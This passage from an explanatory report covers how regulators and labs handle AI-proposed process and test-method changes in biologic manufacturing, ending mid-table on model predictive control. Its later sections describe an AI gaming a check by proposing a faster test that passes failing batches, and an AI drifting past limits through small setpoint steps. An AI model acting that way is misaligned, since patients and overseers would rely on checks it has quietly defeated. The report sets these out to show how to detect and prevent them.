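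EMA's standard timetable for a Type II variation allows 60 days of assessment, but the clock stops while the company answers questions. After the assessment, EMA has up to 15 days to inform the company of the opinion. If it is favourable, the company may make the change 30 days after receiving it. If the company takes 60 days to answer questions and EMA uses all 15 days, the process takes 165 days, or about five and a half months.

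Proposal A is harder to classify. Because the culture could cool to 32.4 °C, the company would have to extend the registered range by 0.1 °C. If it had good data at 32.4 °C, it could argue that the potential for harm was only moderate and file a CBE-30 supplement in the US and a Type IB notification in the EU. Either regulator could disagree and ask for a full application.

The company could avoid that argument by choosing 32.8 °C, which keeps the culture within the registered range. Under the rule for chemical drugs, a company must notify FDA only of changes beyond the variations already provided for in its application. The biologics rule doesn't state this exception, but it covers changes to what the approved application has established. Whether the company must report the new setpoint therefore depends largely on how the file describes the temperature. If the file allows any setpoint that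 keeps the culture within 32.5 to 33.5 °C, moving to 32.8 °C changes nothing in the file. If it specifies a setpoint of 33.0 °C and gives the range only as normal variation around it, the company must report the change.

| Proposal | US filing | EU filing | Typical minimum wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: 31.5 °C | Prior approval supplement | Type II | About four months in the US; five to six in the EU |
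| A: 32.7 °C | CBE-30 if FDA accepts that the potential for harm is moderate | Type IB if the effect would not be significant | 30 days in the US; up to 37 in the EU |
| A revised to 32.8 °C | None if the file allows any setpoint within the range | None on the same condition | None |

These times start when the company files, after it has finished its studies.

### Process changes for medical devices

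Device makers follow separate rules. Since 2 February 2026, FDA's Quality Management System Regulation has required them to follow ISO 13485, an international standard for device quality systems, and some additional US requirements. They must validate any process whose results they cannot fully verify by later inspection or testing, and must control changes to that process.

Whether a manufacturer must notify FDA of a process change depends on how the device reached the market. The highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval. Their makers can usually submit a 30-day notice for a change to a manufacturing procedure or method that affects safety or effectiveness. If an AI system recommended a lower temperature for sealing a pacemaker's case, the maker would validate the new temperature and describe the change and the supporting evidence in the notice. It could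 distribute pacemakers sealed at the new temperature 30 days after FDA received the notice, unless FDA found the notice inadequate. In that case, FDA might ask for more information or require a supplement with a longer review.

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a clearance called a 510(k). Their makers need a new clearance for a process change only if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Otherwise, they document the change in their quality system. FDA has a separate scheme for authorising planned changes to the AI inside a device.

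### Established conditions

Under the ordinary categories, a company often has to judge how a regulator will view each new change. Under ICH Q12, an international guideline on managing medicines after approval, the company and the regulator can settle much of this in advance by agreeing which parts of the file are established conditions and how the company will report a change to each.

Conference slides from the Parenteral Drug Association, PDA (2024), describe established conditions as legally binding. The rest of the technical description is supportive information, which the company can change without a submission. The company would:

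1. identify which materials, settings and controls affect quality, using its development studies;
2. propose established conditions, their limits and a reporting category for changes to each;
3. set them out in a product lifecycle management document;
4. obtain the regulator's agreement, which in the EU takes a Type II variation if the product is already on the market;
5. report later changes under the agreed categories and update the document.

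In the antibody process, the company might propose prior approval for any change to the temperature range and 30 days' notice for a change in feed volume. If its studies showed that varying the stirring speed between 80 and 120 revolutions per minute did not affect quality, it might propose treating adjustments within those limits as supportive information.

How much a company knows about its process affects what it can negotiate with the regulator. Examples in ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* show how more extensive development work can lead to fewer established conditions and more flexible reporting. AI-directed experiments could supply some of this knowledge, including results from settings that worked badly. An optimiser that tests only the most promising settings would supply less, because the company also needs to know where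 quality starts to decline.

With an agreed document, the company could program its AI system to label each recommendation with its filing category. The label would help reviewers plan, but they should not treat "no filing needed" as proof that a change is safe. If new data showed that stirring speed strongly affected clumping, the company should reconsider whether to classify stirring speed as supportive information before relying on that classification.

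*FDA adopts ICH Q12* notes that reporting categories may differ between regions. The same feed adjustment could therefore need a notice in one country and full approval in another.

### Change management protocols

A post-approval change management protocol is a plan for a defined future change. The regulator approves the studies, acceptance criteria and reporting category before the company has the final results. EMA's *Questions and answers on post approval change management protocols (PACMP)* (2025) describes the procedure in the EU. For proposal B, it would work as follows:

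1. The company establishes that the change is feasible, using its small-bioreactor studies, and that it expects to make the change within a stated period.
2. It writes the protocol. This specifies the move from 33.0 to 31.5 °C, the risks to quality, the production batches and tests it will run, and the results it will accept. One criterion might be that the share of antibody without fucose shifts by less than 1.5 percentage points.
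3. It proposes a category for the final filing. This is typically one level below the usual category, so proposal B would drop from Type II to Type IB.
4. EMA reviews the protocol as a Type II variation.
5. After approval, the company carries out the studies exactly as planned.
6. If all results meet the criteria, the company files the data as a Type IB notification and waits up to 37 days.

If the antibody failed the fucose criterion, the company could not use the protocol to make the change. It also could not widen the margin after seeing the result, because changing an acceptance criterion requires another Type II variation. A small departure from the protocol, such as a smaller batch than planned, need not end the procedure if the company can justify it. But the departure rules out a Type IA variation, which the company could have made before notifying anyone.

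The US rules have a similar procedure. FDA approves the protocol through a prior approval supplement, and the approved protocol may then justify a lower reporting category for the change itself. For a biologic, FDA may allow distribution as soon as it receives the final supplement.

A protocol may not save time on a single change. The company waits less after its last production batch, but it must first wait for approval of the protocol. The total time is shorter only if the company can do useful work during that first wait, such as modifying the cooling system. The greater benefit may be that the company learns, before paying for the production batches, which results the regulator will accept.

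### What a protocol could cover for a stream of AI proposals

An AI system that reruns after every batch may recommend 31.5 °C this month and a richer feed the next. A company might hope to get one protocol approved for all such recommendations. The conditions that EMA sets would allow only part of this:

| What the company wants to pre-authorise | Could a protocol cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
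| A move to 31.5 °C | Yes | The company can define the change, studies and criteria now |
| A move to 31.5 °C with a matching cut in feed | Yes, if it makes both changes together | The changes are related and share one set of data |
| Repeated replacement of one nutrient with an equivalent from another supplier | Possibly | The same specific tests and criteria would have to suit every replacement |
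| Unrelated changes to temperature, filters and packaging | No, not in one protocol | Each needs its own studies |
| A complete redesign of the process | Probably not | The company could not easily define every necessary study in advance |
| Any change that needs new animal or clinical data | No | EMA does not allow protocols for such changes |
| Whatever setting the model recommends next | No | Nobody can yet say what the change is |

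EMA strongly recommends using protocols only for changes that a company is highly likely to make on schedule and whose feasibility it has already investigated. A new recommendation from a model meets neither condition until the company has selected it, tested it and decided to make the change.

When a regulator approves a protocol, it does not also approve the model that suggested the change. Suppose EMA approves the protocol for 31.5 °C, and the optimiser then recommends 31.8 °C because of new data. The company cannot use the new setpoint just because the same system proposed both. It would have to amend the protocol or file the change in the usual way.

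Reusing a protocol is the most promising option for a stream of proposals, but it suits changes that vary little. If the protocol needs adapting to each product or site, EMA may refuse it or let the company keep it without the lower reporting category. In the second case, the company would gain predictability but not a faster procedure.

### How a design space differs

A protocol is a plan for testing a change, which the regulator approves before the company runs the tests. For a design space, the company runs the tests first, and the regulator then approves a range of settings within which the company may make changes without filing again.

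A design space also differs from a list of separate ranges because it covers combinations. Suppose the company's experiments show that the average percentage of clumped antibody follows this equation:

clumped antibody = 1.10 + 0.10*x* + 0.01*f* + 0.02*xf*

Here *x* is the number of degrees below 33.0 °C, and *f* is the percentage increase in feed. The last term is the interaction between the two. The company wants the average to stay at or below 1.40%.

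| Setting | Average clumped antibody |
|---|---|
| 33.0 °C, usual feed | 1.10% |
| 31.5 °C, usual feed | 1.25% |
| 33.0 °C, 10% more feed | 1.20% |
| 31.5 °C, 10% more feed | 1.65% |

Each change is acceptable alone, but the two together are not. Separate ranges of 31.5 to 33.0 °C and 0 to 10% more feed would include this combination. A design space based on the equation would exclude it, because at 31.5 °C it would allow only about 3.7% more feed.

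Under the European Commission guidelines, a company can describe a design space in a table or as an equation. It must support the description with a risk assessment and development studies, which may include process modelling or experiments that vary several settings together. A new design space for a manufacturing step needs a Type II variation, while extending an approved one needs a Type IB variation.

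A design space suits frequent small adjustments to the same few settings better than a protocol does. The optimiser could recommend 32.1 °C after one batch and 31.9 °C after another. Neither change would need a filing if the whole operating band stayed inside the approved region, but both would still go through change control.

A design space requires much more evidence than a single change. To move to 31.5 °C, the company needs data around that temperature, but for a design space it must know how quality behaves throughout the region, including at combinations it may never use. The equation is also only as reliable as the experiments behind it. A design space that covers temperature and feed does not give the company freedom to change acidity, even if a model recommends it with high confidence.

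### When one country has approved and another has not

A company that sells the antibody worldwide may have to file proposal B dozens of times. ISPE's *ICH Q12 Transformational Product Life Cycle Management* (2020) reported that worldwide approval of even simple manufacturing changes could take more than five years. This is an industry figure, as is the One-Voice-of-Quality paper's estimate of "years". It also predates the EU's new guidelines, but those cannot speed up approvals elsewhere.

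A company can't use one process everywhere until the slowest regulator has approved the change. Suppose each of 20 regulators has a 95% chance of approving it within two years, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 approve it in that time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Until then, the company can keep the tank at 33.0 °C for everyone and give up the extra yield, or it can run some batches at 31.5 °C for countries that have approved the change and others at 33.0 °C for the rest. If the approving countries take 70% of its output, the average gain would be about 5.6% instead of 8%, before the cost of running two processes.

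A company that runs both processes must track which one made each batch and prevent staff from shipping batches made at 31.5 °C to a country that has not approved that temperature. It should also check whether each approval adds 31.5 °C as an alternative to 33.0 °C or replaces it. If the approval replaces 33.0 °C, the company may no longer be able to send that country new batches made at 33.0 °C, even in a shortage.

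A stream of AI proposals would make this much worse. If the company files one change a year and each takes five years to be approved everywhere, five changes could be pending at once, and different countries could require as many as six versions of the process. Ramnarine and colleagues warn that pending changes with unpredictable timelines increase the risk of drug shortages.

The company could reduce the number of versions by collecting recommendations and filing a few well-studied changes together. In the EU, authorities handle a group of variations under the highest type in the group, so adding a minor change to proposal B would subject both to the Type II procedure. The company also cannot make a major change count as minor by splitting it into small ones, because the Commission expects it to consider the overall effect of several minor changes made at the same time.

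### The argument over slow approvals

Ramnarine and colleagues argue that the current system delays changes that would improve a medicine or protect its supply. They want companies with effective quality systems to manage more changes internally or by notifying regulators. They also suggest that regulators rely on each other's assessments of the same change.

Their case is strongest when delay exposes patients to a risk. Suppose an AI system finds a setting that halves the rate of contaminated batches. While the company waits for the last approvals, it must keep using the worse process for some countries, so an approval system meant to protect patients would prolong a known hazard.

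The main argument for prior approval is that it lets a regulator check whether the clinical trial results still apply to the product being sold. Patients in the antibody's trials received material made at about 33.0 °C. Their results support the safety and effectiveness of antibody made at 31.5 °C only if the two products are sufficiently alike. The company will rarely repeat the trials after a process change, so it relies on laboratory comparisons. Someone has to judge whether those comparisons would detect a difference that matters to patients. Because the company has a financial interest in that judgment, there is good reason for an outside reviewer to examine it.

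This argument justifies a careful review of proposal B, but it is a much weaker reason for 20 separate reviews of the same data. Later reviewers might catch something the first one missed, and a country may have its own reasons for caution, such as a hot climate that makes storage harder. Otherwise, repeating the review adds delay and does little to protect the link to the trials. The industry's proposal that regulators share assessments is therefore more convincing than its request to replace prior approval with notices.

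A company's case for fewer approvals also depends on how effective its quality system is. The One-Voice-of-Quality paper said in 2020 that regulators had never explained how a company could demonstrate this. PIC/S published a checklist for inspectors in 2021 that partly answers the question. A company that wants more freedom to act on AI recommendations could use the checklist to show how well its past changes worked and which ones its experts rejected or reversed.

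## Changing test procedures in regulated laboratories

The case for proposal B depends on laboratory tests, including the one that measures clumped antibody. AI systems can also propose changes to those tests, such as a shorter incubation or a faster instrument run. The laboratory usually has a chance to catch a batch spoiled by a bad process change, but a bad change to the test can remove that chance.

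People in all kinds of laboratories call such a proposal a "protocol change", but they mean different things by it. The antibody company might deal with four kinds of laboratory. Its own quality-control laboratory tests each batch, a contract laboratory studies the antibody's safety in animals, a clinical laboratory tests blood from patients, and a calibration laboratory checks the tank's temperature probe.

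| Laboratory | What usually changes | Evidence needed | Who approves | Who may carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug quality control | The procedure for testing batches | Validation, or verification for a permitted adjustment | The quality unit, and the regulator where the approval file requires it | Analysts trained on the procedure in force |
| Clinical | The way staff test patients' specimens | Performance data that the laboratory establishes itself | The laboratory director | Staff whom the director has authorised in writing |
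| Non-clinical safety | The plan for one study | A scientific reason, and an assessment of the effect on the study | The study director | Trained staff assigned to the study |
| Testing and calibration | A standing method, or its use on one job | Validation, or a technical justification for a single departure | Authorised staff, and the customer for a departure | Staff authorised for that method |

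### Drug quality-control laboratories

A laboratory validates a test procedure by showing that it measures what it should well enough for its purpose. ICH guideline Q14 covers developing a procedure, and Q2(R2) covers validating it. GMP Publishing's *ICH* reports that ICH adopted them together in 2023 to cover a procedure's whole life cycle. Q2(R2) took effect in the EU on 14 June 2024 (EMA, 2023). The guideline applies to revised procedures as well as new ones (EMA, *ICH Q2(R2) Validation of analytical procedures*), so a company cannot treat a faster version of an old test as already validated.

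Q14 encourages companies to write an analytical target profile, a statement of what a test must measure and how accurately, before they choose a technique. For clumped antibody, the profile might require the test to measure any level from 0.2% to 2.4% to within a tenth of the true value. Reviewers can then judge an AI system's proposed test against that requirement instead of against the convenience of the old test.

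Under US drug rules, a laboratory that modifies an established method must get the quality unit's approval, record the reason for the change, and keep data showing that the new version is at least as accurate and reliable for the material it tests. Saving 18 minutes can be the recorded reason, but the laboratory still needs the data on accuracy and reliability.

Many tests come from a pharmacopoeia, an official book of standards for medicines, such as the United States Pharmacopeia (USP). A laboratory that uses one of these tests as written has to verify that it works with its own product, equipment and staff, but does not have to validate it from the beginning. The laboratory may validate an alternative method, but in a dispute the result from the official method determines whether the product complies.

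Pharmacopoeias also allow some adjustments without full revalidation. The best-known list is in USP chapter 621 on chromatography, a technique that separates a mixture by pumping it through a packed column. Taylor (2023), in *Allowable Changes to Chromatography Methods for HPLC*, dates the current version to December 2022 and notes that the European, British and Japanese pharmacopoeias followed in January 2023. Laboratories originally needed these adjustments to pass system suitability, a check that the instrument and column are separating properly that day.

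The limits are numerical, so software can apply them. For liquid chromatography with a constant solvent mixture, a laboratory may change the column's length and the size of the particles inside it if the ratio of length to particle size stays between 25% below and 50% above the original. Suppose a tablet's official impurity test takes 30 minutes on a 250 mm column with 5 µm particles. The ratio is 50,000. An AI system looking for a faster run might find these options:

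| Column | Particles | Ratio | Change in ratio | Approximate run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 mm (official) | 5 µm | 50,000 | None | 30 minutes |
| 150 mm | 3 µm | 50,000 | None | 11 minutes |
| 75 mm | 3 µm | 25,000 | −50% | 5 minutes |

The run times apply if the laboratory raises the flow rate by two-thirds, as the chapter's formula requires for the smaller particles. Changing to the 150 mm column is a permitted adjustment, but the 75 mm column is outside the limits, so the laboratory would have to validate the test again before using that column.

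Even for a permitted adjustment, USP tells users to verify that the method is still suitable by checking whichever performance characteristics the change could affect. *Allowed changes in LC Methods acc. USP 34, Section 621 (Updated 2022)*, from the instrument maker Agilent, lists a permitted column temperature change of up to 10 °C for some liquid chromatography methods but only 5 °C for others, depending on the type of run. If an AI system proposes a small adjustment each month, the changes could together take a test far from the original even though each stays within its limit.

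Chapter 621 is less useful for a company's own tests, which most antibody makers use. If the marketing approval describes the test, the company must follow that description or change it through the same filing categories as any other registered detail.

### Clinical laboratories

Clinical laboratories test specimens from patients. In the US, they work under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers. CLIA classifies every test as waived, moderate complexity or high complexity. Waived tests are simple and carry little risk.

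What a laboratory has to prove depends on whether it follows the manufacturer's instructions. Section 493.1253, in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, sets these minimum requirements for moderate- and high-complexity tests:

| Performance characteristic | FDA-cleared test, used as instructed | FDA-cleared test, modified |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, precision and the range of results it can report | Show that results match the manufacturer's claims | Establish by the laboratory's own studies |
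| Normal values | Confirm that the manufacturer's suit the laboratory's patients | Establish |
| Analytical sensitivity (the smallest amount the test can detect) | Not required | Establish |
| Analytical specificity (whether other substances interfere) | Not required | Establish |

CMS guidance lists a change in incubation time or temperature as an example of a test modification. An AI system might recommend shortening a 30-minute incubation to 20 minutes because the longer time delays results in the emergency department. A laboratory that adopts this change can no longer rely on the manufacturer's studies and must do its own before it reports any patient results from the modified test.

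The change also makes a moderate-complexity test high-complexity. *CLIA Corner* (2019), a guide from the State Hygienic Laboratory at the University of Iowa, says that changing a waived test does the same. A small clinic that does not meet the staffing requirements for high-complexity testing so could not use the 20-minute version, however good its data were. The guide also tells laboratories to state on the patient's report that they determined the test's performance themselves and that FDA has not cleared or approved the test.

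CMS counts any change that could affect performance as a modification, which leaves room for argument about minor changes. CLN Stat, a newsletter for clinical laboratory scientists, described a fluorescence test whose instructions specify a 100-watt mercury lamp. If the laboratory buys a microscope with an LED instead, experts may disagree about whether it has modified the test. An AI system that suggests many small improvements will raise this question often, so the laboratory should record its answer each time.

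The laboratory director has to approve, sign and date every change to a procedure before staff use it. Under eCFR's *Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities*, the director of a high-complexity laboratory may delegate duties to qualified people but remains responsible for their work. The director also specifies in writing which procedures each person may perform. One director may run as many as five laboratories and only has to visit each one once every six months. A director with that workload could easily sign a well-written AI draft without having seen the test run, so the technical supervisor's review of the data is very important.

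CMS has proposed a rule that would stop requiring board certification for doctoral scientists who direct high-complexity laboratories. The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine opposes it (ADLM, 2026). If CMS adopts the rule, laboratory directors would still have to approve AI-recommended changes, but some might not have passed a specialist examination.

FDA does not usually review a laboratory's own modifications before they are used. In 2024 it issued a rule to regulate laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and uses, as medical devices, but a federal court struck down the rule on 31 March 2025. MedTech Dive reported that FDA declined to appeal, and FDA (2025) restored the earlier wording of its regulations, effective 19 September 2025. CLP, a laboratory trade magazine, described the result as a return to enforcement discretion, the policy under which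 FDA claimed authority over these tests but generally did not use it. The evidence for a shorter incubation is therefore assessed mainly by the laboratory, its director and its CLIA inspectors.

Federal agencies are considering stricter requirements for that evidence. On 16 July 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for comments on updating CLIA, but changed no rules. According to Mondaq's *The Future Of Lab Compliance* (2026), they asked how laboratories validate modified tests and how they use and monitor AI in interpreting results. A bill introduced in May would create a public database with summaries of each test's validation and require laboratories to report errors that caused serious harm (ARUP Laboratories, *Clinical Labs Review Proposed Legislation To Modernize Oversight of Lab-Developed Tests*, 2026). ARUP, which develops its own tests, welcomed the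 proposal.

Many clinical laboratories, in the US and elsewhere, also hold accreditation to ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories. Like CLIA, it lets a laboratory verify a method used as intended but requires validation of one it has modified. Unlike CLIA, it explicitly requires the laboratory to review the clinical impact of a change to a validated method and decide whether to go ahead before adopting it. A 20-minute incubation might meet every performance limit and still be a poor idea if it slightly shifts results that doctors compare with a patient's earlier ones.

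### Non-clinical safety laboratories

Before people receive a new medicine, laboratories study its safety in animals and cells. These studies follow good laboratory practice (GLP), a separate set of rules from GMP. Under GLP, a protocol is the written plan for one study. The study director, the scientist responsible for the whole study, must sign and date every change to the approved protocol. Section 58.120 of the US rules also requires a recorded reason for each change. An independent quality assurance unit checks that staff follow the protocol, but it does not approve changes to it.

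Suppose the antibody company's contractor is halfway through a 90-day study in rats. An AI system analyses the first results and suggests taking blood 12 hours after each dose instead of 24, because the antibody's level probably peaks earlier. Even with a validated blood test, the study director has to judge whether the study could still answer its original question, because the 12-hour samples would not be directly comparable with the 24-hour samples already collected. Adding a 12-hour sample and keeping the 24-hour one would avoid this problem, if the rats can safely lose the extra blood.

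If an AI system proposes a shorter incubation for a blood test that a laboratory uses in all its studies, the change affects a standard operating procedure. Under US rules, the laboratory's management must authorise significant changes to these procedures in writing, and the study director must authorise any departure from them within a study. The same suggestion can therefore need approval from both.

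### Testing and calibration laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for laboratories that test or calibrate things for customers, such as drinking water and temperature probes. When a laboratory changes a validated method, it must determine whether the change affects the original validation and, if so, validate the method again. To depart from a method once, the laboratory needs a documented technical justification, authorisation and the customer's acceptance. The customer therefore has the right to refuse a departure made by an AI system, such as shortening a test.

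The standard also requires a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to have a decision rule, which states how it allows for measurement uncertainty. Suppose the limit for lead in water is 10 µg/L and the laboratory's uncertainty is 1 µg/L. A cautious rule would pass only samples that read 9 or less. If a faster method doubles the uncertainty, the same rule would pass only samples that read 8 or less. If the laboratory kept the old cutoff of 9, it would report more passes than the evidence supports.

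### A faster test for clumped antibody

The antibody company measures clumps by sending a sample through a column of porous beads. Clumps are too large to enter most of the pores, so they come out before single antibody molecules. The instrument draws a peak for each, and software reports the clump peak as a percentage of the total, with a limit of 2.0%. The run takes 30 minutes.

An AI system tasked with reducing turnaround time proposes a shorter column and a 12-minute run. Analysts test 40 past batches with the old and new methods. The average is 1.1% with each, and almost all paired results differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. An equivalence test on the average would probably pass, and the change looks safe.

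But the shorter column does not separate the two peaks fully. The software counts a sliver of the main peak as clumps, which adds 0.44 points to every result, and it misses 40% of the real clumps because they are hidden under the main peak. The new reading is therefore:

reading = 0.44 + 0.6 × true percentage

| True clumped antibody | 12-minute reading | Error | Decision from the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
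| 0.7% | 0.86% | +0.16 | Pass, correctly |
| 1.1% | 1.10% | 0 | Pass, correctly |
| 1.5% | 1.34% | −0.16 | Pass, correctly |
| 2.2% | 1.76% | −0.44 | Pass, wrongly |
| 2.6% | 2.00% | −0.60 | Pass, wrongly |

The two errors cancel at 1.1%, where most batches are, but not near the limit, so the laboratory would release batches with as much as 2.6% clumped antibody. A correlation coefficient would not reveal the problem, because readings that rise by only 0.6 percentage points for each one-point rise in the true value still fall on a straight line.

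Routine batches could not expose the fault because none of them was close to failing. The analysts need samples with known, higher levels, which they can prepare by adding clumped antibody to a clean batch. For an impurity, Q2(R2) expects the validated range to extend to 120% of the limit, or 2.4% here. It also recommends at least nine measurements of accuracy across three or more levels. With acceptance limits that the experts set in advance, the results might be:

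| Characteristic | Acceptance limit | Result for the 12-minute run | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity: separation of the two peaks | Resolution of at least 1.5 | 1.1 | No |
| Accuracy at 1.0%, 2.0% and 2.4% | 90 to 110% of the true value | 104%, 82% and 78% | No |
| Response: rise in reading per true point | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.60 | No |
| Lower end of the range | A clump-free sample reads below 0.2% | 0.44% | No |
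| Repeatability: six tests of one sample | Relative standard deviation up to 5% | 3% | Yes |
| Intermediate precision: different days, analysts and instruments | Relative standard deviation up to 8% | 5% | Yes |
| Robustness: small changes in flow and temperature | Shift of up to 0.1 points | 0.05 | Yes |

The acceptance limits are invented, and a company would derive its own from the risk to patients. The results are wrong but nearly identical, so the run passes every consistency check, and a reviewer who saw only the last three rows would think the test excellent.

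A faster test can also miss more bad samples without being biased, if its results vary more. Suppose a batch contains 2.2% of a substance limited to 2.0%. An unbiased test with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points would pass the batch about 2% of the time. A faster unbiased test with a standard deviation of 0.3 points would pass it about 25% of the time.

The analysts should therefore concentrate their samples around the limit. Samples at 5% would be easy to detect, so they would provide little evidence about the difficult cases. The analysts should also account for the uncertainty in a small panel. If the test correctly fails 20 out of 20 samples at 2.2%, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, they would need 59 samples without a miss.

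### Changing a test to obtain passing results

A test result is out of specification when it falls outside the limits a product must meet. US drug rules require a company to investigate such a result and to reject a product that fails its specification. Under FDA's guidance, first issued in 2006 and revised in 2022, the investigation starts in the laboratory. The analyst and a supervisor look for an error, such as a wrong dilution or a faulty instrument, and keep the original solutions so they can re-examine them. If they find a clear cause, they can invalidate the result and repeat the test. Otherwise, the result stands while the company extends the investigation to production.

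Any retesting must follow a plan that fixes the number of tests in advance. Otherwise, a laboratory could keep testing until a batch passed, which FDA calls testing into compliance. Suppose the limit for clumped antibody is 2.0%, a batch truly contains 2.1%, and the test has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The batch would pass a single test about 16% of the time. If the laboratory could run up to five tests and accept the first pass, the batch would get through 58% of the time. The company also can't average a failing result with later passing ones to bring the figure under the limit.

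Switching to another method after a failure could serve the same purpose. A batch that fails at 2.2% on the 30-minute run would pass at 1.76% on the 12-minute run. The out-of-specification rules prevent this because the original result remains valid unless the investigation finds a laboratory error. A lower result from a new method is not evidence of such an error.

However, these rules apply only after a result fails. If the company had already adopted the 12-minute run, the first test of the batch would have given 1.76% and nobody would have investigated. Validating the new run near the limit before adopting it protects against this.

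An AI system may propose this kind of change without any intention to deceive. If the company asks it to raise the proportion of batches that pass, it could recommend a process that makes cleaner antibody or a test that detects fewer clumps. Both earn the same score, and a new test is much quicker and cheaper to try than a new process. An objective based on turnaround time creates the same risk, because it does not penalise a shorter run for missing a bad batch.

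The effect on proposal B would be large. If the company changed the test and the temperature together, the low Ppk (process performance index) at 31.5 °C would disappear from the record:

| Batches made at 31.5 °C | 30-minute run | 12-minute run |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading | 1.25% | 1.19% |
| Standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Ppk | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Expected failures | 1 in 740 | 1 in 30 million |

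The antibody is identical in both columns. To avoid being misled, the company should validate the new test on antibody from the existing process before measuring the 31.5 °C batches by both methods.

The laboratory should also rewrite the objective. It could ask for the fastest run that measures samples at 2.0% and 2.4% to within a tenth of their true values, rather than simply the fastest run. The final check should use a separate panel of known failing samples, chosen by someone who is not responsible for output or turnaround time. As with any test data, the AI system should not have access to the results.

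Some changes that raise the pass rate are legitimate. For example, preparing a sample can make antibody clump, so that an old test fails good batches. The company can check for this by testing samples of known content and measuring some of them with an unrelated technique, such as spinning them at high speed to separate clumps by weight. If the results show that the old test reads too high, the company has good grounds to replace it.

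## Deciding who or what may carry out the change

Suppose the antibody company has good evidence for proposal B, its quality unit's approval, and the agreement of regulators in some of its markets. Operators must still run the tank at 33.0 °C until the company releases the change into operation. To release it, the company decides when the new temperature takes effect, which batches it covers, and whether a person or software may set it.

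### Releasing the change into operation

The tank's control system runs a recipe, which is the computer-readable form of the master production record. Approving a change request does not alter the recipe. Before operators can use a new version, the company needs several things in place:

- **The recipe.** Version 13, with a setpoint of 31.5 °C, will replace version 12. ICH Q7, the guideline for active ingredients, asks one person to sign the master instructions and someone in the quality unit to check and sign them.
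- **The operators.** Everyone who will run the new version has trained on it.
- **The materials.** The larger harvest needs more of the solutions that purify the antibody, and the warehouse must have them in stock.
- **The batches.** A written rule states which batches use the new version.

The last item needs careful wording because a culture takes 14 days. "Version 13 applies from 3 May" does not specify what to do with a batch already in the tank. A clearer rule would apply version 13 to cultures started at or after 06:00 on 3 May and list the countries where the company may sell the product.

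If one operator has missed the training, the company can start on time and keep that operator off the new version. If the purification materials have not arrived, it should delay the start, because it might lose a batch that it cannot purify.

### Releasing the finished batch

Releasing a change lets staff make future batches in a new way, while releasing a batch lets the company use or sell something it has already made. In the US, the quality unit has the authority to release batches. In the EU, a Qualified Person (QP), a named professional with legally defined qualifications, must certify each batch of a finished medicine. For the antibody, the quality unit releases the active ingredient, and the QP later certifies the filled vials. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* reports that QP certification of veterinary medicines has been part of directly applicable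 EU rules since 16 July 2026.

A correctly executed change can still produce a batch that fails its tests, or one that passes them but is unsuitable for a particular market. If a country has not approved 31.5 °C, the QP cannot certify a batch made at that temperature for sale there.

Under Annex 16 of the EU's GMP guide, the QP may certify a batch after an unexpected deviation if the batch meets its registered specifications and the company has assessed the effect. This provision would not apply if an operator deliberately set 31.5 °C before the effective date, because the deviation would not be unexpected.

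*AI in GMP*, an article by the consultancy EY, lists batch-release recommendations among the next uses of AI. A Qualified Person could consider such a recommendation, but would still have to make the decision and certify the batch personally.

### Four arrangements for AI

An AI system's authority depends on what it can do to the recipe and the equipment. A company could choose among four arrangements:

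| Arrangement | Permissions | Records | Failure to expect | What current rules allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Reads copies of data; has no link to the control system | The question, the answer and the operator's action | An operator follows advice that departs from the approved recipe | Advice is possible, but staff must follow the procedure in force |
| Draft recipe | Writes drafts; cannot change the live recipe | The draft, the model version, all differences from the old recipe, and signatures | A signer misses an unrequested change | People may use the draft after they check, approve and sign it |
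| Adjustment within limits | Changes specified settings within fixed limits | Each measurement, calculation and adjustment | A faulty sensor or outdated model leads to a series of poor settings | Validated automatic control is acceptable; how far this extends to AI is less settled |
| Control of the limits or recipe | Changes the limits or the live recipe | Every old and new value, with the approval for each change | Small changes accumulate into a different process | Each change needs human approval, and sometimes a regulator's |

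The EU's draft Annex 22 would also exclude generative AI from any of these arrangements that counts as a critical application.

Even if the AI can only give advice, an operator can still type a bad recommendation into the control system. PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a draft revision of the EU's rules on computerised systems, asks for plausibility checks on manually entered critical values, where applicable. Fixing the temperature in the recipe, with no field for operators to change it, is a stronger control.

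The main danger with a draft recipe is a mistake in a part that nobody meant to change. Suppose the recipe has 200 values and proposal B should alter four of them. Before signing, the engineer should use software to compare versions 12 and 13. If it finds five differences, the engineer must explain or remove the extra one. If it finds three, the AI system may have changed the setpoint but left an alarm unchanged.

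Allowing AI to change its own limits can defeat their purpose. If a system lowered the temperature by 0.1 °C after each batch, every step would be smaller than the controller's normal 0.3 °C variation. After 15 batches, the tank would be 1.5 °C cooler, a change as large as proposal B but without its studies or approvals. In production, the system should instead submit any new limit as a draft for people to assess.

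### Model predictive control

Automatic adjustment predates today's AI agents. Oil refineries began using model predictive control in the 1970s. Such a controller uses a model of the process to predict the effects of possible adjustments, makes the best one its limits allow, and then measures again.

Suppose such a controller adjusts the nutrient feed to keep glucose in the antibody tank at 4.0 g/L. The culture is at 33.0 °C, and the company has validated feed rates from 10% below to 10% above the usual rate. Every six hours, the controller does the following:

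1. **Measure.** A sensor reports that glucose is 3.85 g/L.
2. **Predict.** The model assumes that the cells consume 1.0 g/L every six hours and that the usual feed replaces exactly that amount. Each additional 1% of feed therefore raises glucose by 0.01 g/L per six hours. The controller predicts glucose at 6, 12 and 18 hours for different feed rates.
3. **Optimise under constraints.** For each rate, the controller squares the three predicted differences from 4.0 g/L and adds them. It looks for the lowest total, but only among rates within the validated limits.
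4. **Act.** The controller sets the pump to the chosen rate. Six hours later, it takes a new measurement and repeats the calculation.

| Change in feed | Predicted glucose at 6, 12 and 18 hours (g/L) | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
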